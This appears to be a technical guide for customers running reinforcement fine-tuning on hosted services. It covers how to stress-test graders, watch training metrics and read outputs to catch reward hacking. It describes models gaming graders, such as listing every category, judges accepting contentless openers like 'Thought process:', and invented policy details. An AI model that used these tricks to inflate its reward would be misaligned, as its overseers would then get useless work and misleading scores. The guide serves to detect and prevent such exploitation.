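ranking accuracy = pairs in which the better answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, and a tie counts as a miss. Suppose the carrier's grader gives an expert's reply 0.8, a mediocre reply with the right category 0.7 and a reply with the wrong category 0.2. It orders all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Suppose it also gives 0.9 to the response that lists every category, which should score below both acceptable replies. This adds two pairs, both in the wrong order, so accuracy falls to three pairs out of five, or 60%.

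The last measure is the standard deviation of the scores when the same grader scores the same response several times. It is zero for a string check but may not be for a model grader. When the grader is a reasoning model, OpenAI doesn't let customers change the temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

GRPO magnifies this noise when responses are close in quality. If one of four equally good responses gets a higher score by luck, training reinforces it as strongly as if it were much better than the others. The noise is tolerable if it is small compared with the score gap between good and bad responses. If it is about as large as that gap, the customer should tighten the grading prompt or average several scores for each response.

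### A worked example: OpenAI's security questionnaire

OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning includes a complete grader. The task is to answer questions about the security policy of Copernicus, a fictional company. Each response has a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. Half of the reward comes from an exact match on the label, and the other half comes from GPT-4o, which compares the explanation with a reference answer and the policy text.

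OpenAI supplies three training rows, whose correct labels are "yes", "needs review" and "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would get two labels right and average (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 0.33, before receiving any credit from GPT-4o for its explanations. The three test rows have the same labels in the same order, so the validation reward would be no lower. OpenAI offers these rows only as an illustration, but the calculation is worth doing on any dataset. An untrained model that averages 0.4 on this grader may have done little better than one that always answers "yes".

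The "needs review" row asks whether the company has had a third-party security audit or penetration test in the past 12 months. The policy doesn't mention either. This is how some bad answers to that question would fare:

| Label given | Explanation given | Label half | Explanation half, going by the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs review | (empty) | 0.5 | 0 |
| needs review | A polished paragraph on data retention | 0.5 | 0 |
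| needs review | "SOC 2, GDPR, audit, penetration testing" | 0.5 | Unclear |
| yes, no, needs review | A correct explanation | 0 | 0.5 |
| yes | A correct explanation, which contradicts the label | 0 | 0.5 |
| yes | "Copernicus passed a penetration test in March" | 0 | 0 or 0.25 |

The exact match works well against the carrier's trick, since a response that lists all three labels gets no credit for them. The contradictory answer is harder to catch. GPT-4o's prompt contains neither the question nor the label, so nothing in the grader checks that the answer's two halves agree.

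The invented penetration test has two possible scores because the rubric contradicts itself. The rubric gives 0 to an explanation that makes up policy details, but one of its scored examples gives half marks to the claim that Copernicus encrypts data in transit, which isn't in the policy. If GPT-4o followed that example, a model that answered every question with a confident "yes" could average up to 0.75 on the three training rows, with full marks on two and 0.25 on the third. An honest answer to the audit question would still score higher, so training should favour honesty on that row as long as the model sometimes answers honestly. A few calls to the run endpoint would show how GPT-4o scores the invented test, and the customer could then correct the example.

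### Best-of-n probing

A person has to imagine all of these bad answers, but best-of-n probing gets them from the model. The customer samples n responses to a prompt from the untrained model, scores them all and reads the one with the highest score. If it is the best answer, the grader ranked it correctly. If it is strange, training is likely to reinforce what is strange about it. With a pass/fail grader, many responses will tie for first place, and the customer should read several of them.

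This selection imitates training in a small way, because it too favours whatever the grader likes. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the model's normal behaviour is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking every response the model might write on a scale from 0 to 1, by the share of responses that score lower. A single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, so its density is 1. The best of n responses has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at point u. The divergence is the logarithm of the second density divided by the first, averaged over best-of-n responses, which is ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 64 this gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ties make the true figure smaller.

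Training can change a model's outputs much more than best-of-64 sampling can. Best-of-64 makes any given response at most 64 times as common, so a trick that the untrained model uses once in a million responses remains very rare. Training has no such limit, because each update changes the model that produces the next batch. Selection alone would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach a KL divergence of 10 nats from the untrained model.

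An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates the difference. Before training, the grader accepted 69.5% of the model's answers, and 56% of the accepted answers were wrong. Best-of-n would probably have left that 56% roughly unchanged, because a pass/fail grader gives no reason to choose one accepted answer over another. After the model was trained on only 320 sampled responses, the grader accepted 99.4% of its answers, and 98% of those were wrong.

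The number of prompts matters as well as n. If the carrier's model lists all four categories once in a thousand responses, 64 samples for one complaint have only a 6% chance of including such a response. Drawing 64 samples for each of 50 complaints raises the chance to 96%, and the carrier has only 50 winners to read.

How often the untrained model exploits the grader is a poor guide to how quickly exploitation will spread during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. Models that exploited the grader more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach a 50% exploitation rate. The learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt all changed the timing. A customer whose probe finds an exploit therefore has good reason to fix the grader, even if the untrained model rarely uses that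 exploit.

### How often graders accept bad answers

Most of the evidence on trivial answers concerns model graders. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with a collapsed training run in which the model wrote little more than openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and the judge accepted them. They then tested a range of judges with ten contentless responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The questions came from five datasets, and every judge was given the correct answer.

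The table shows how often five of these judges accepted the contentless responses and how well they agreed with people on ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
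| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two-thirds of the responses with no substance. A customer who compared it with human graders on normal answers, as OpenAI and AWS advise, would have found nothing wrong.

These models are old by the standards of December 2026, but so are the ones some hosted services offer. OpenAI's list of permitted judges runs from GPT-4o to o4-mini, and the security questionnaire uses GPT-4o.

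The standard remedies had mixed results. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five cut the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked better in mathematics. On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-72B went from accepting 87.6% of the contentless responses to none. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and Zhao and colleagues point out that answers to such questions often can't be judged without the question. They also trained their own judge, Master-RM-7B, on 20,000 extra examples of opening sentences marked as wrong. A customer who can't retrain the judge could put a few such examples in the grading prompt, though Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

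Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran a similar test with 13 kinds of bad answer on 471 mathematics problems. The most vulnerable judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accepted 77.9% of the answers that gave an explanation instead of a result. Judges that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool, and the best of them accepted at most 0.4% of any of the six main kinds of bad answer.

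The two studies report very different results for Qwen2.5-72B, probably because they used different judging prompts and questions. Huang and colleagues found that it accepted only 0.4% of empty symbols and no gibberish. A judge's published pass rate is therefore no substitute for testing it with one's own prompt and data.

Huang and colleagues also found a weakness that hadn't shown up in training. One small judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted more than 20% of several kinds of bad answer, yet a model trained against it never exploited this. They suspect the model wasn't strong enough to find the flaw. If so, a customer who switched to a stronger model but kept the same judge might see the flaw exploited.

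Code and format checks fail too. Ray planted common bugs in small graders for arithmetic, tool calls and programming, and the graders accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers respectively. On its own, requiring a marked final answer cut the arithmetic figure to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. Ray wrote both the bugs and the attacks, so the clean result after the fixes is not very surprising. The more useful finding is that an automated search, choosing from a fixed pool of templates, found an exploit in the arithmetic grader within two calls in 94 of 100 trials and within four calls in all of them.

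Rajan tested graders written by other people, namely the test suites in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 22.4% of the 49 tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the real fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. The tests were the same both times, so the pass rate depends on the attacking model as much as on the grader. A customer should use the strongest model available to write the bad answers.

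### Automated searches for failures

Several methods search for failures without relying on a fixed list. Zhao and colleagues looked for phrases similar in meaning to those that had already worked. One of these, "Mental process", which is close to "Thought process:", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of grade-school problems. *AdvJudge-Zero* looks for short control tokens that flip a judge's verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, reports that tokens found by searching a judge's own likely outputs raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review treats this as an upper bound. More realistic tokens fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time and other judges at most 23% of the time.

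REFORM, a method from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the grader's scores to guide the writing of test answers. The grader here is a reward model, which learns to score responses from people's preferences between pairs of answers. To find a bad answer with a high score, REFORM starts with a model trained to prefer bad answers. At each word, it picks one of that model's most likely continuations that the reward model scores highly, with an adjustment for fluency. The result should be a bad answer that reads naturally and scores well. The same procedure in reverse finds good answers with low scores.

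Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the most influential 5% of the training examples in two datasets about harmful content, then retrained the reward model with the failures added. This increased one training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. The new reward models were generally more robust when the test responses contained padding, repetition or misspellings. Their accuracy on normal pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

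REFORM was clearly better than simpler methods at finding good answers with low scores. But random edits and prompted rewrites did about as well at finding bad answers with high scores, which are the ones that lead to exploitation. REFORM also needs a score for every partial sentence and access to the writing model's word probabilities, which would be slow and awkward with a hosted judge. For a hosted customer, it is more practical to ask a model for wrong answers, score them, and ask for variations on those that scored best. When Ray tried one round of this, the share of test answers that exploited the buggy graders rose to 100%, from between 51% and 89%.

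### Why calibration is a different test

In its guides for coding agents, Microsoft tells customers to calibrate the grader, which is easy to confuse with testing it for loopholes. To calibrate it, customers run the untrained model's answers through the grader and set the pass mark so that a target share fail. That share is 25% to 50% in one guide and 30% to 50% in another, which survives as *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a copy on the third-party directory SkillsMP. In the second guide, Microsoft also calls a task too easy if more than 90% of answers pass, and tells customers to recalibrate whenever the data change.

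The targets make sense for learning, since GRPO needs groups in which some responses score higher than others. With a pass/fail grader, groups of eight and a 40% failure rate, about 98% of groups are mixed. With a 5% failure rate, only about 34% are. (This assumes that all prompts are equally hard.)

None of this shows whether the grader passes the right answers. The carrier's grader could fail 40% of the untrained model's answers, in the middle of both target ranges, and still pass every response that listed all four categories. A failure rate in the recommended range also leaves more reward to gain from exploitation than a lower rate would. A trick that always works raises the average reward by 0.4 if honest answers pass 60% of the time, but by only 0.1 if they pass 90% of the time.

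Calibration can still expose a lenient grader by accident. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models answered short factual questions and could say "I don't know" for half marks. At its default setting, one judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained on its scores learned never to say "I don't know." At stricter settings, the judge accepted 50% or 35%. Fewer answers pass at those settings, but a customer would have to read some of the answers to know whether the wrong ones now fail.

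### Flaws that nobody thought to test

The main objection to testing the grader first is that training exposes flaws no tester imagined. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of its training environments before training began, but says "the real test came during training". The project eventually merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories. In *Gaia2*, a model learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code until the judge accepted them, an exploit no tester would have included in a list of bad answers. Choosing a more accurate judge in advance doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time reduced exploitation but did not end it.

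The objection is correct, but it is a reason not to rely on the test alone. Many of the Avalon-M1 faults were also ordinary. One environment included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, another left the correct fix in the project's version history, and a third contained problems that had no text. A more thorough inspection could have found these faults beforehand. The carrier has far less to inspect, with one task and a two-part grader.

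Developers can add unexpected flaws to the test set so that the next run starts with a better grader. The *Gaia2* developers added a style check to their judge, and the exploit did not return in later experiments. Some evidence suggests that fixing known weaknesses in advance changes which flaws the model finds during training. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, a model trained with an ordinary judge ended up submitting blank answers, while a judge hardened against such attacks rarely accepted wrong answers, and those it did accept were coherent but mistaken attempts at the mathematics.

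## The case for watching the training metrics

Some exploits appear only after training has begun, and a customer might first notice them in the job's charts. The service updates these as the job runs, at no extra charge. In OpenAI's sample log, a step takes about 12 minutes, so the 20-step job would take about four hours. A customer who saw a problem at step 5, about an hour in, could stop the job and avoid most of the bill, because OpenAI charges for training time and for the tokens the model uses. AWS also bills its multi-turn service by the token.

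The charts cover all 96,000 of the carrier's responses, and software can monitor them overnight. Bedrock sends its training metrics to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, which can alert the customer when a metric crosses a chosen limit. Fireworks AI's *Monitor Training* advises customers to check a job within its first 15 to 30 minutes, when a mistake has cost very little.

A false alarm may also cause little disruption, since OpenAI's customers can resume a job they have paused. Fireworks customers can't resume a cancelled job, so they would have to start a new one from the last checkpoint.

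### What each service reports

OpenAI and Microsoft report much the same core metrics, and Microsoft adds four more for jobs where the model uses tools. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models* has the longest list, which covers Bedrock. AWS reports a different set for agents trained on SageMaker.

| Service | Rewards | Behaviour | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mean training and validation reward, in total and for each grader | Reasoning tokens | Parse errors, missing fields, grader crashes |
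| Microsoft | Mean training and validation reward; grader scores at each checkpoint | Reasoning tokens; with tools, calls per attempt and tokens per call | Parse errors; with tools, delays and tool errors |
| Amazon Bedrock | Mean, highest and lowest training reward; validation reward | Entropy, response length | Gradient norm, clipped updates, unfinished responses |
| Amazon SageMaker, multi-turn | Mean reward, share of attempts scoring zero, groups with tied scores, validation reward, pass@k | Turns per attempt | Longest response, which shows whether any hit the token limit |
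| Fireworks AI | Mean training and validation reward | No summary figure; customers can open single responses | Training loss, failed attempts |

A parse error means the grader couldn't read the response, often because it wasn't in the required format. Entropy at one position in a response is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Services report an average over many positions. The gradient norm is the size of the change to the model's weights indicated by the latest batch. Pass@k is the share of prompts on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

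These lists also omit some useful metrics. AWS doesn't list a separate reward for each part of a Bedrock customer's grader, so the carrier would have to log its category and reply scores from its own grading code. Fireworks' standard dashboard doesn't show KL divergence, advantages or the number of tied groups. To get those figures, customers have to use its Training API and write their own training loop.

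### Why the reward jumps from step to step

Some batches of prompts are easier than others. Suppose the carrier's job takes 40 complaints per step. Half of its complaints are easy, with an average reward of 0.9, and half are hard, with an average of 0.3. A batch with 25 easy complaints would average 0.675, and a batch with 15 would average 0.525, even if the model had not changed. With random batches, the average reward would differ from the previous step's by more than 0.13 in about one step in 20.

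The simplest remedy is to average the training reward over each full pass through the data. Each of the carrier's passes takes 10 steps and covers the same 400 complaints, so their averages are comparable. Validation reward also uses the same prompts every time, but the sample may be small. The token counts in OpenAI's sample log imply that its validation reward of 0.675 came from only 20 responses, so the standard error could be as high as 0.10.

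This noise can hide an exploit while it spreads. Suppose the carrier's model lists all four categories in one response in a thousand, and the odds of its doing so double with every step. (Real growth is less regular.) If honest responses average 0.6 and the trick earns 0.9, the reward would rise like this:

| Step | Responses using the trick | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
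| 7 | 11% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 51% | 0.15 |
| 13 | 89% | 0.27 |

The rise stands out from the noise only when about half of the responses use the trick. By then the exploit is well established, but most of the job's 150 steps remain.

Fireworks lists exploitation among the possible causes of a reward that rises and then crashes. A crash is weak evidence of exploitation, since a working exploit keeps the reward high. AWS treats a crash after 40 to 80 steps as a training problem and first recommends stopping training on responses from older versions of the model.

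### Seven patterns and what else could cause them

| Pattern | If the model is exploiting the grader | If it is learning honestly | Causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward jumps | A trick that works on most prompts has spread | The model has learned the required format, so answers that were already right begin to score | An easy batch |
| One sub-grader rises while the others stall | The model has found a shortcut in one part | One skill is easier to learn | The stalled part is noisy or broken |
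| Scores within a group tie | All the responses use the same trick | The model has mastered the prompt | The grader gives everything the same score |
| Entropy falls | The model repeats one winning response | The model is surer of its answers | The training method itself lowers entropy |
| Parse errors change | Unreadable responses earn credit, or tidy ones earn credit without being right | Errors fall early on | A wrong field name, or responses cut off at the token limit |
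| Tool calls vanish or multiply | The agent skips necessary lookups, or pads its work with useless ones | The agent chooses better tools and repeats itself less | A limit on calls, or a tool that has stopped working |
| Outputs become alike | One stock reply goes to everyone | Replies follow the same correct format | A low temperature, or a task with few possible answers |

Every pattern in the table has at least one innocent explanation, and for some of them the innocent explanation is the more likely one.

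### One sub-grader rises alone

Suppose the carrier's average validation reward rises from 0.50 to 0.70, which looks like a successful job. The separate scores show that the gain came entirely from the category check, which rose from 0.50 to 0.95, while the reply score fell from 0.50 to 0.45. The two parts count equally, so the new average is (0.95 + 0.45) ÷ 2, or 0.70.

Two different models could produce those figures. One names the right category 95% of the time. The other lists all four categories in 90% of its responses and names the right one in half of the rest, which also gives 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95.

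If the carrier has 100 validation replies whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the change in the reply score is about 0.035, so the fall of 0.05 could easily be chance. The rise of 0.45 in the category score is too large to be chance.

One part of the reward often moves first even when the model isn't exploiting the grader. Early in this job, the category check returns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.5, twice that of the reply score. If the two scores are independent, the category check accounts for 80% of the variance in the total reward. Group-relative training uses differences in that total, so at first the model mostly learns to choose the right category.

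The carrier does know that the whole gain came from the category string check, the part of its grader most likely to have a simple loophole. If it had seen only the combined figure, it would have had no reason to suspect that check more than the reply score.

### Scores within a group tie

Ties become common as the pass rate nears 100%. With a pass/fail grader and groups of 16, 44% of groups tie at a 95% pass rate and 85% at 99%. The calculation is the same whether the responses pass honestly or by a trick, so an increase in ties at high pass rates shows only that the grader provides little further training signal.

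SageMaker customers can tell whether tied groups are scoring high or low, because the service reports the average reward both over all groups and over only the groups that didn't tie. If the second average is lower, the tied groups are scoring above average, and the model has either mastered those prompts or found an exploit for them. If it is higher, the tied groups are scoring below average, which suggests that the task is too hard or that the grader rejects the model's format. AWS mentions the first case only as a sign that the model has stopped learning from many of its attempts.

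When all the responses in a group tie, AWS advises cutting the group from eight responses to four and using more prompts per step. More prompts should help, but smaller groups tie more often at any pass rate. At a 90% pass rate, the share of tied groups would rise from 43% to 66%.

Fireworks stops a job automatically if every response gets the same score for a whole epoch. This should catch a grader that always returns 0 or always returns 1. It would catch an exploit only after the model was using it on every prompt.

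### Entropy falls

According to AWS's post on Bedrock, an entropy of 0.8 to 1.1 indicates healthy exploration. If AWS uses natural logarithms, as most training software does, that is like choosing among two or three equally likely tokens at each position. AWS also expects entropy to decline gradually and then level off in a healthy run, and regards entropy that stays high and flat as a sign that the model isn't learning from the reward.

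Entropy can end far below that range in ordinary training. In *ReCo* (2026), a small mathematics model trained with standard GRPO finished at 0.04, and one trained with the paper's proposed method for keeping responses more varied finished at 0.16. In the best-performing run of *RC-GRPO* (2026), which trained agents to call tools, entropy fell from 0.079 to 0.037 while the reward improved. An alarm set at AWS's lower limit would have gone off in both studies.

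Entropy can fall even when there is nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained three small models from different families on random rewards. Entropy fell in all of them, and it still fell when the random rewards came from other distributions. The cause is clipping, which limits how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability. The upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it, but when the two limits are the same size, entropy falls overall.

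High entropy doesn't show that training is going well either. *Engineering and algorithmic interventions for multimodal post-training at Microsoft scale* (Challapally, 2026) describes training agents for Microsoft's Copilot. The average reward rose while the agents became less robust and failed more often at long tasks. The team didn't notice for two weeks because the dashboard looked healthy. They then tried entropy regularisation, which rewards a model for keeping its outputs varied. Entropy stayed high, but training kept reinforcing the wrong behaviour.

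A fixed entropy threshold is therefore of little use. It makes more sense to compare a job's entropy with that of an earlier, healthy job on the same model and task, and to read some responses if it drops much faster.

### Parse errors change

OpenAI considers a small share of parse errors normal, especially early in training. As the model learns the format, that share should shrink and the reward will rise, even if the model learns nothing else.

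A persistently high share usually means the customer has set the response format wrongly or pointed the grader at the wrong field. With agents, responses may also be hitting the token limit. AWS advises raising the limit if more than 5% of attempts reach it.

The most dangerous errors may not appear on the chart. Microsoft tells customers that their grading code should handle every error and always return a number. Suppose the carrier's code does this by returning a neutral 0.5 whenever it can't read a response. On hard complaints, where honest responses average 0.3, an unreadable response would score higher. Training would then teach the model to break the format, and the service would record no errors because the carrier's code had handled them. Returning 0 instead would remove the incentive, and the carrier could count the failures in its own log.

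### Tool calls vanish or multiply

Challapally describes Copilot agents that could delegate work to sub-agents, subject to hard limits. Some stopped running sub-agents in parallel, and others went to the opposite extreme and started sub-agents they didn't need. The agents obeyed the limits almost perfectly, so a chart of rule violations would have looked excellent even as they became useless.

Legitimate learning also changes tool use. Scale AI, a training-data supplier, found that its agent moved from fuzzy searches to targeted lookups, repeated itself less and learned to stop when it had finished. InfoQ (2025), reporting on a talk by OpenAI staff, describes trained agents that took fewer rounds of tool calls. Customers can also deliberately reduce tool calls by including a limit in the reward, according to a summary of another OpenAI talk by the conference organiser AI Engineer.

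The number of calls is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they worked. Microsoft's count of tool errors can help, since a tool that has stopped working could explain why an agent no longer calls it. AWS measures whether attempts finish separately from whether they are correct. If most attempts finish but few are correct, AWS suggests redesigning the reward. If many attempts run out of turns, the turn limit is probably too low. AWS wants fewer than 10% of attempts to end this way.

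### Outputs become alike

None of the services in the table reports how similar the responses are to one another. On Bedrock, a customer could watch whether the longest and shortest responses converge, but responses of the same length can differ completely. (Growing length is a separate warning sign with its own complications.)

Fireworks suggests three causes when a model gives the same response to every prompt. The temperature may be too low, the model may have found one response that scores well everywhere, or the grader may accept only one kind of answer. The second cause is exploitation if the response is useless. The carrier's model would be harder to catch by looking for identical responses, because it could list the same four categories every time and still write a different reply to each customer.

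### Experiments on detecting exploitation from the metrics

No published study seems to have tested how often a hosted service's own metrics detect exploitation or raise false alarms. The closest evidence comes from researchers who ran the training themselves.

The most direct test is in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a study of image generation. Mean reward, the spread of rewards and KL divergence all proved unreliable for detecting exploitation. At step 300, when the model was already exploiting its rewards, the reward statistics differed drastically between prompts. Because each step used different prompts, no threshold on those statistics would have worked.

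The experimenters then held the prompt fixed and generated 50 images at each of several steps. Human experts judged that exploitation began at step 200 and that one reward caused it. KL divergence spiked, but the figures for all the rewards changed suddenly at the same time, so the spike didn't show which one caused the exploitation. Language models may behave differently, though the problem of changing prompts is the same.

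*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much information it takes just to tell when an exploit began. The researchers planted biases in graders and reproduced six kinds of exploitation. They measured the gap between the biased reward and a clean one, and how common the shortcut was among high-scoring responses. They placed the onset at the first step where both measures had crossed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common answer, which five authors then checked without seeing the labels. The onset varied widely between biases. A hosted customer has only the biased reward, so this method wouldn't work from a dashboard.

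Deng and colleagues had more success predicting when exploitation would begin. Their simulator learns from a handful of smaller training runs and predicts the median onset under new settings with a relative error of 11.3%. A customer could use that prediction to decide when to start looking. However, the method needs earlier runs in which somebody has identified the exploit, and runs with the same settings can still differ widely.

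Averages can miss other serious problems. In Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the average reward, entropy and KL divergence all stayed steady while training was becoming unstable. Microsoft's engineers saw the problem only when they looked separately at what the model wrote after a tool call and at the most extreme 5% of changes in its token probabilities. This was instability rather than exploitation, but an average could hide an exploit confined to one kind of prompt in the same way. The carrier could guard against that by plotting the reward for each category of complaint.

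*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a model can adopt a flattering tone with hardly any effect on overall KL divergence. It also warns that a metric becomes less trustworthy once training optimises against it, for example when it is added to the reward. Looking at a chart doesn't cause this problem within a single run, but a customer who keeps changing the settings until the chart looks right will gradually cause it.

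The survey also covers more specialised detectors. One makes controlled changes to the model's responses during training to test whether irrelevant features affect the grader's score. The carrier could try this by deleting the extra categories from a response and scoring it again. Another looks for outliers in a reward model's internal representations, which customers of a hosted judge normally can't see.

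### What a suspicious curve is good for

The rewards come from the suspect grader, and legitimate learning also changes entropy, tool calls and the other metrics. No threshold on these metrics can therefore prove that a model is exploiting its grader, and normal values can't rule it out.

The metrics are still useful because they show where to look. In the spreading-trick example, the reward climbed between steps 7 and 13, and the category check would account for most of the rise. The carrier could pause the job, take a dozen responses with perfect category scores from before the climb and a dozen from after it, and read them side by side. The carrier would read only 24 of the 96,000 responses, and nearly all of the later dozen would list four categories.

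## The case for reading the model's outputs

Customers can use charts to decide where to look, but somebody still has to read the responses, mainly because a reader can recognise an exploit that nobody thought to measure.

A stress test contains only the bad answers its designers thought of, and a dashboard shows only the metrics an engineer chose. Suppose the carrier repairs its string check and trains again. This time the model learns to end every reply with "This covers all the compensation rules that apply to you", and the model grader, which scores coverage, gives it extra credit. The category is right, the length is normal and no two replies are the same, so nothing on the dashboard looks wrong. A claims handler reading the replies would question the repeated sentence by the second or third one, especially if that reply had left out a rule.

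Reading the outputs also helps with fixing the grader. The carrier would learn from a poor score on another measure that it had a problem, but the sentence itself shows which part of the grading prompt to rewrite.

### What a customer can read on each service

| Service | Responses | What comes with them | The model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until Evals closed | Validation responses from each validation step | Prompt and grader output | Token counts |
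| Microsoft | Validation responses from each evaluation | Prompt and grade | Token counts |
| Amazon Bedrock | Those sent to the customer's own grading function | Whatever the function logs | Only what reaches the function |
| Fireworks AI | Training responses, step by step | Prompt, score, tool calls, and reasons for the score if the grader gives any | Any that is part of the output text |

Fireworks AI makes it easiest to read the model's outputs. Its customers can open any response in a table or export the data as a CSV or JSON file.

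On Microsoft's service, customers can set how often evaluations run and how many samples each one uses. Both settings default to automatic, so anyone who plans to read many responses should set them before starting the job. Customers can also use the grading prompt to request explanations of a model grader's scores. An explanation is useful for finding out how a response exploited the grader, but it isn't a reliable way to judge whether the response is good, because it comes from the same grader that was exploited.

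Bedrock's console shows graphs of reward, loss and accuracy, according to AWS, but customers can easily get the responses too. HKU SPACE's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*, a copy of an AWS walkthrough, describes how Bedrock sends each generated response to the customer's Lambda function for scoring. A few extra lines in that function could save every response. At two kilobytes each, the carrier's 96,000 responses would take up under 200 megabytes. Customers can also generate new responses from intermediate checkpoints, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) recommends for evaluation and debugging.

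Customers of Tinker and Together AI can save whatever the model produces. Google's customers can at least send prompts to the finished model and read its responses.

The biggest gap is in the reasoning that a reasoning model writes before its answer. In OpenAI's sample log, the model used an average of about 3,330 reasoning tokens per training response, out of roughly 3,376 tokens. Someone who read every final answer in that job would have seen at most a few per cent of what the model wrote.

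### The closure of OpenAI's Evals

Evals let OpenAI's customers follow the same prompts through every validation step of a job. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing the product. Existing evaluations were to become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API were to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI's Evals guide still gave those dates on 24 November. On 1 December, the day after the deadline, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) still described the closure as scheduled. That doesn't confirm that the product went offline on time, but customers should assume they can no longer open their old runs.

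OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source tool that runs evaluations from a configuration file and displays the results on the customer's own computer. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) describes copying the prompts, test cases and graders across by hand. A user of OpenAI's forum, cboisen, looked for a button to export an evaluation to Promptfoo and couldn't find one (*Deprecation notice*).

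Promptfoo can produce new responses, but to recover those a model gave halfway through training, a customer needs a saved copy of the evaluation or a checkpoint that still works. If an exploit raised the validation reward, the three checkpoints OpenAI keeps probably all date from after it took hold, leaving only the base model for comparison. Pausing the job early would have avoided this by saving an extra checkpoint. None of these checkpoints will work if OpenAI has shut down o4-mini.

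Gonzales also warns that a release process may report success when its tests never ran. A company whose release script calls Evals should check that the script still produces responses for someone to read. OpenAI's notice covers its own dashboard and API, but not the evaluations that Microsoft links to its training jobs.

### A reading procedure

Providers tell customers to read outputs but give little detail on how. AWS, for example, advises SageMaker customers to inspect sample outputs by hand, without suggesting which outputs or how many. The carrier could do it like this:

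1. Take the 100 validation complaints and generate a response to each from the base model, two or three intermediate checkpoints and the latest one, with the same settings throughout.
2. Score every response with the training grader, and keep the scores of the separate parts.
3. From the latest checkpoint, pick the 20 responses with the highest scores.
4. Add the 20 whose scores rose most compared with the base model's response to the same complaint.
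5. Add the 20 on which the category check and the reply grader disagree most.
6. Add a random sample, here one response to each of the 100 complaints. (Some will already be in the pile, which saves a little work.)
7. Mix in some of the base model's responses, shuffle everything, and remove the scores and checkpoint names.
8. Ask the readers whether they would send each reply to a customer, and whether anything about it seems strange.
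9. Restore the scores and names. Put the responses to each complaint side by side, from the base model to the latest checkpoint, and count how often each strange feature appears.

The highest-scoring responses are the most useful to read first because training favours whatever scores well. Suppose 2% of responses contain an exploit, and all of them score in the top tenth. One in five responses in the top tenth then contains an exploit, so reading ten responses from that group gives an 89% chance of finding at least one. Reading ten chosen at random from all the responses gives an 18% chance.

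Some exploits don't score high enough to appear at the top of the ranking. In the earlier example, unreadable responses to hard complaints get a neutral 0.5, which puts them in the middle, but their scores have risen a lot. Comparing the sub-graders' scores catches another kind of exploit, such as a response that lists every category and then barely replies to the customer. The string check gives it full marks and the model grader gives it almost none, so its total is unremarkable.

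The random sample is slower, but it doesn't depend on a guess about where exploits are most common. It also contains the only outputs the carrier can use to estimate how often an exploit occurs.

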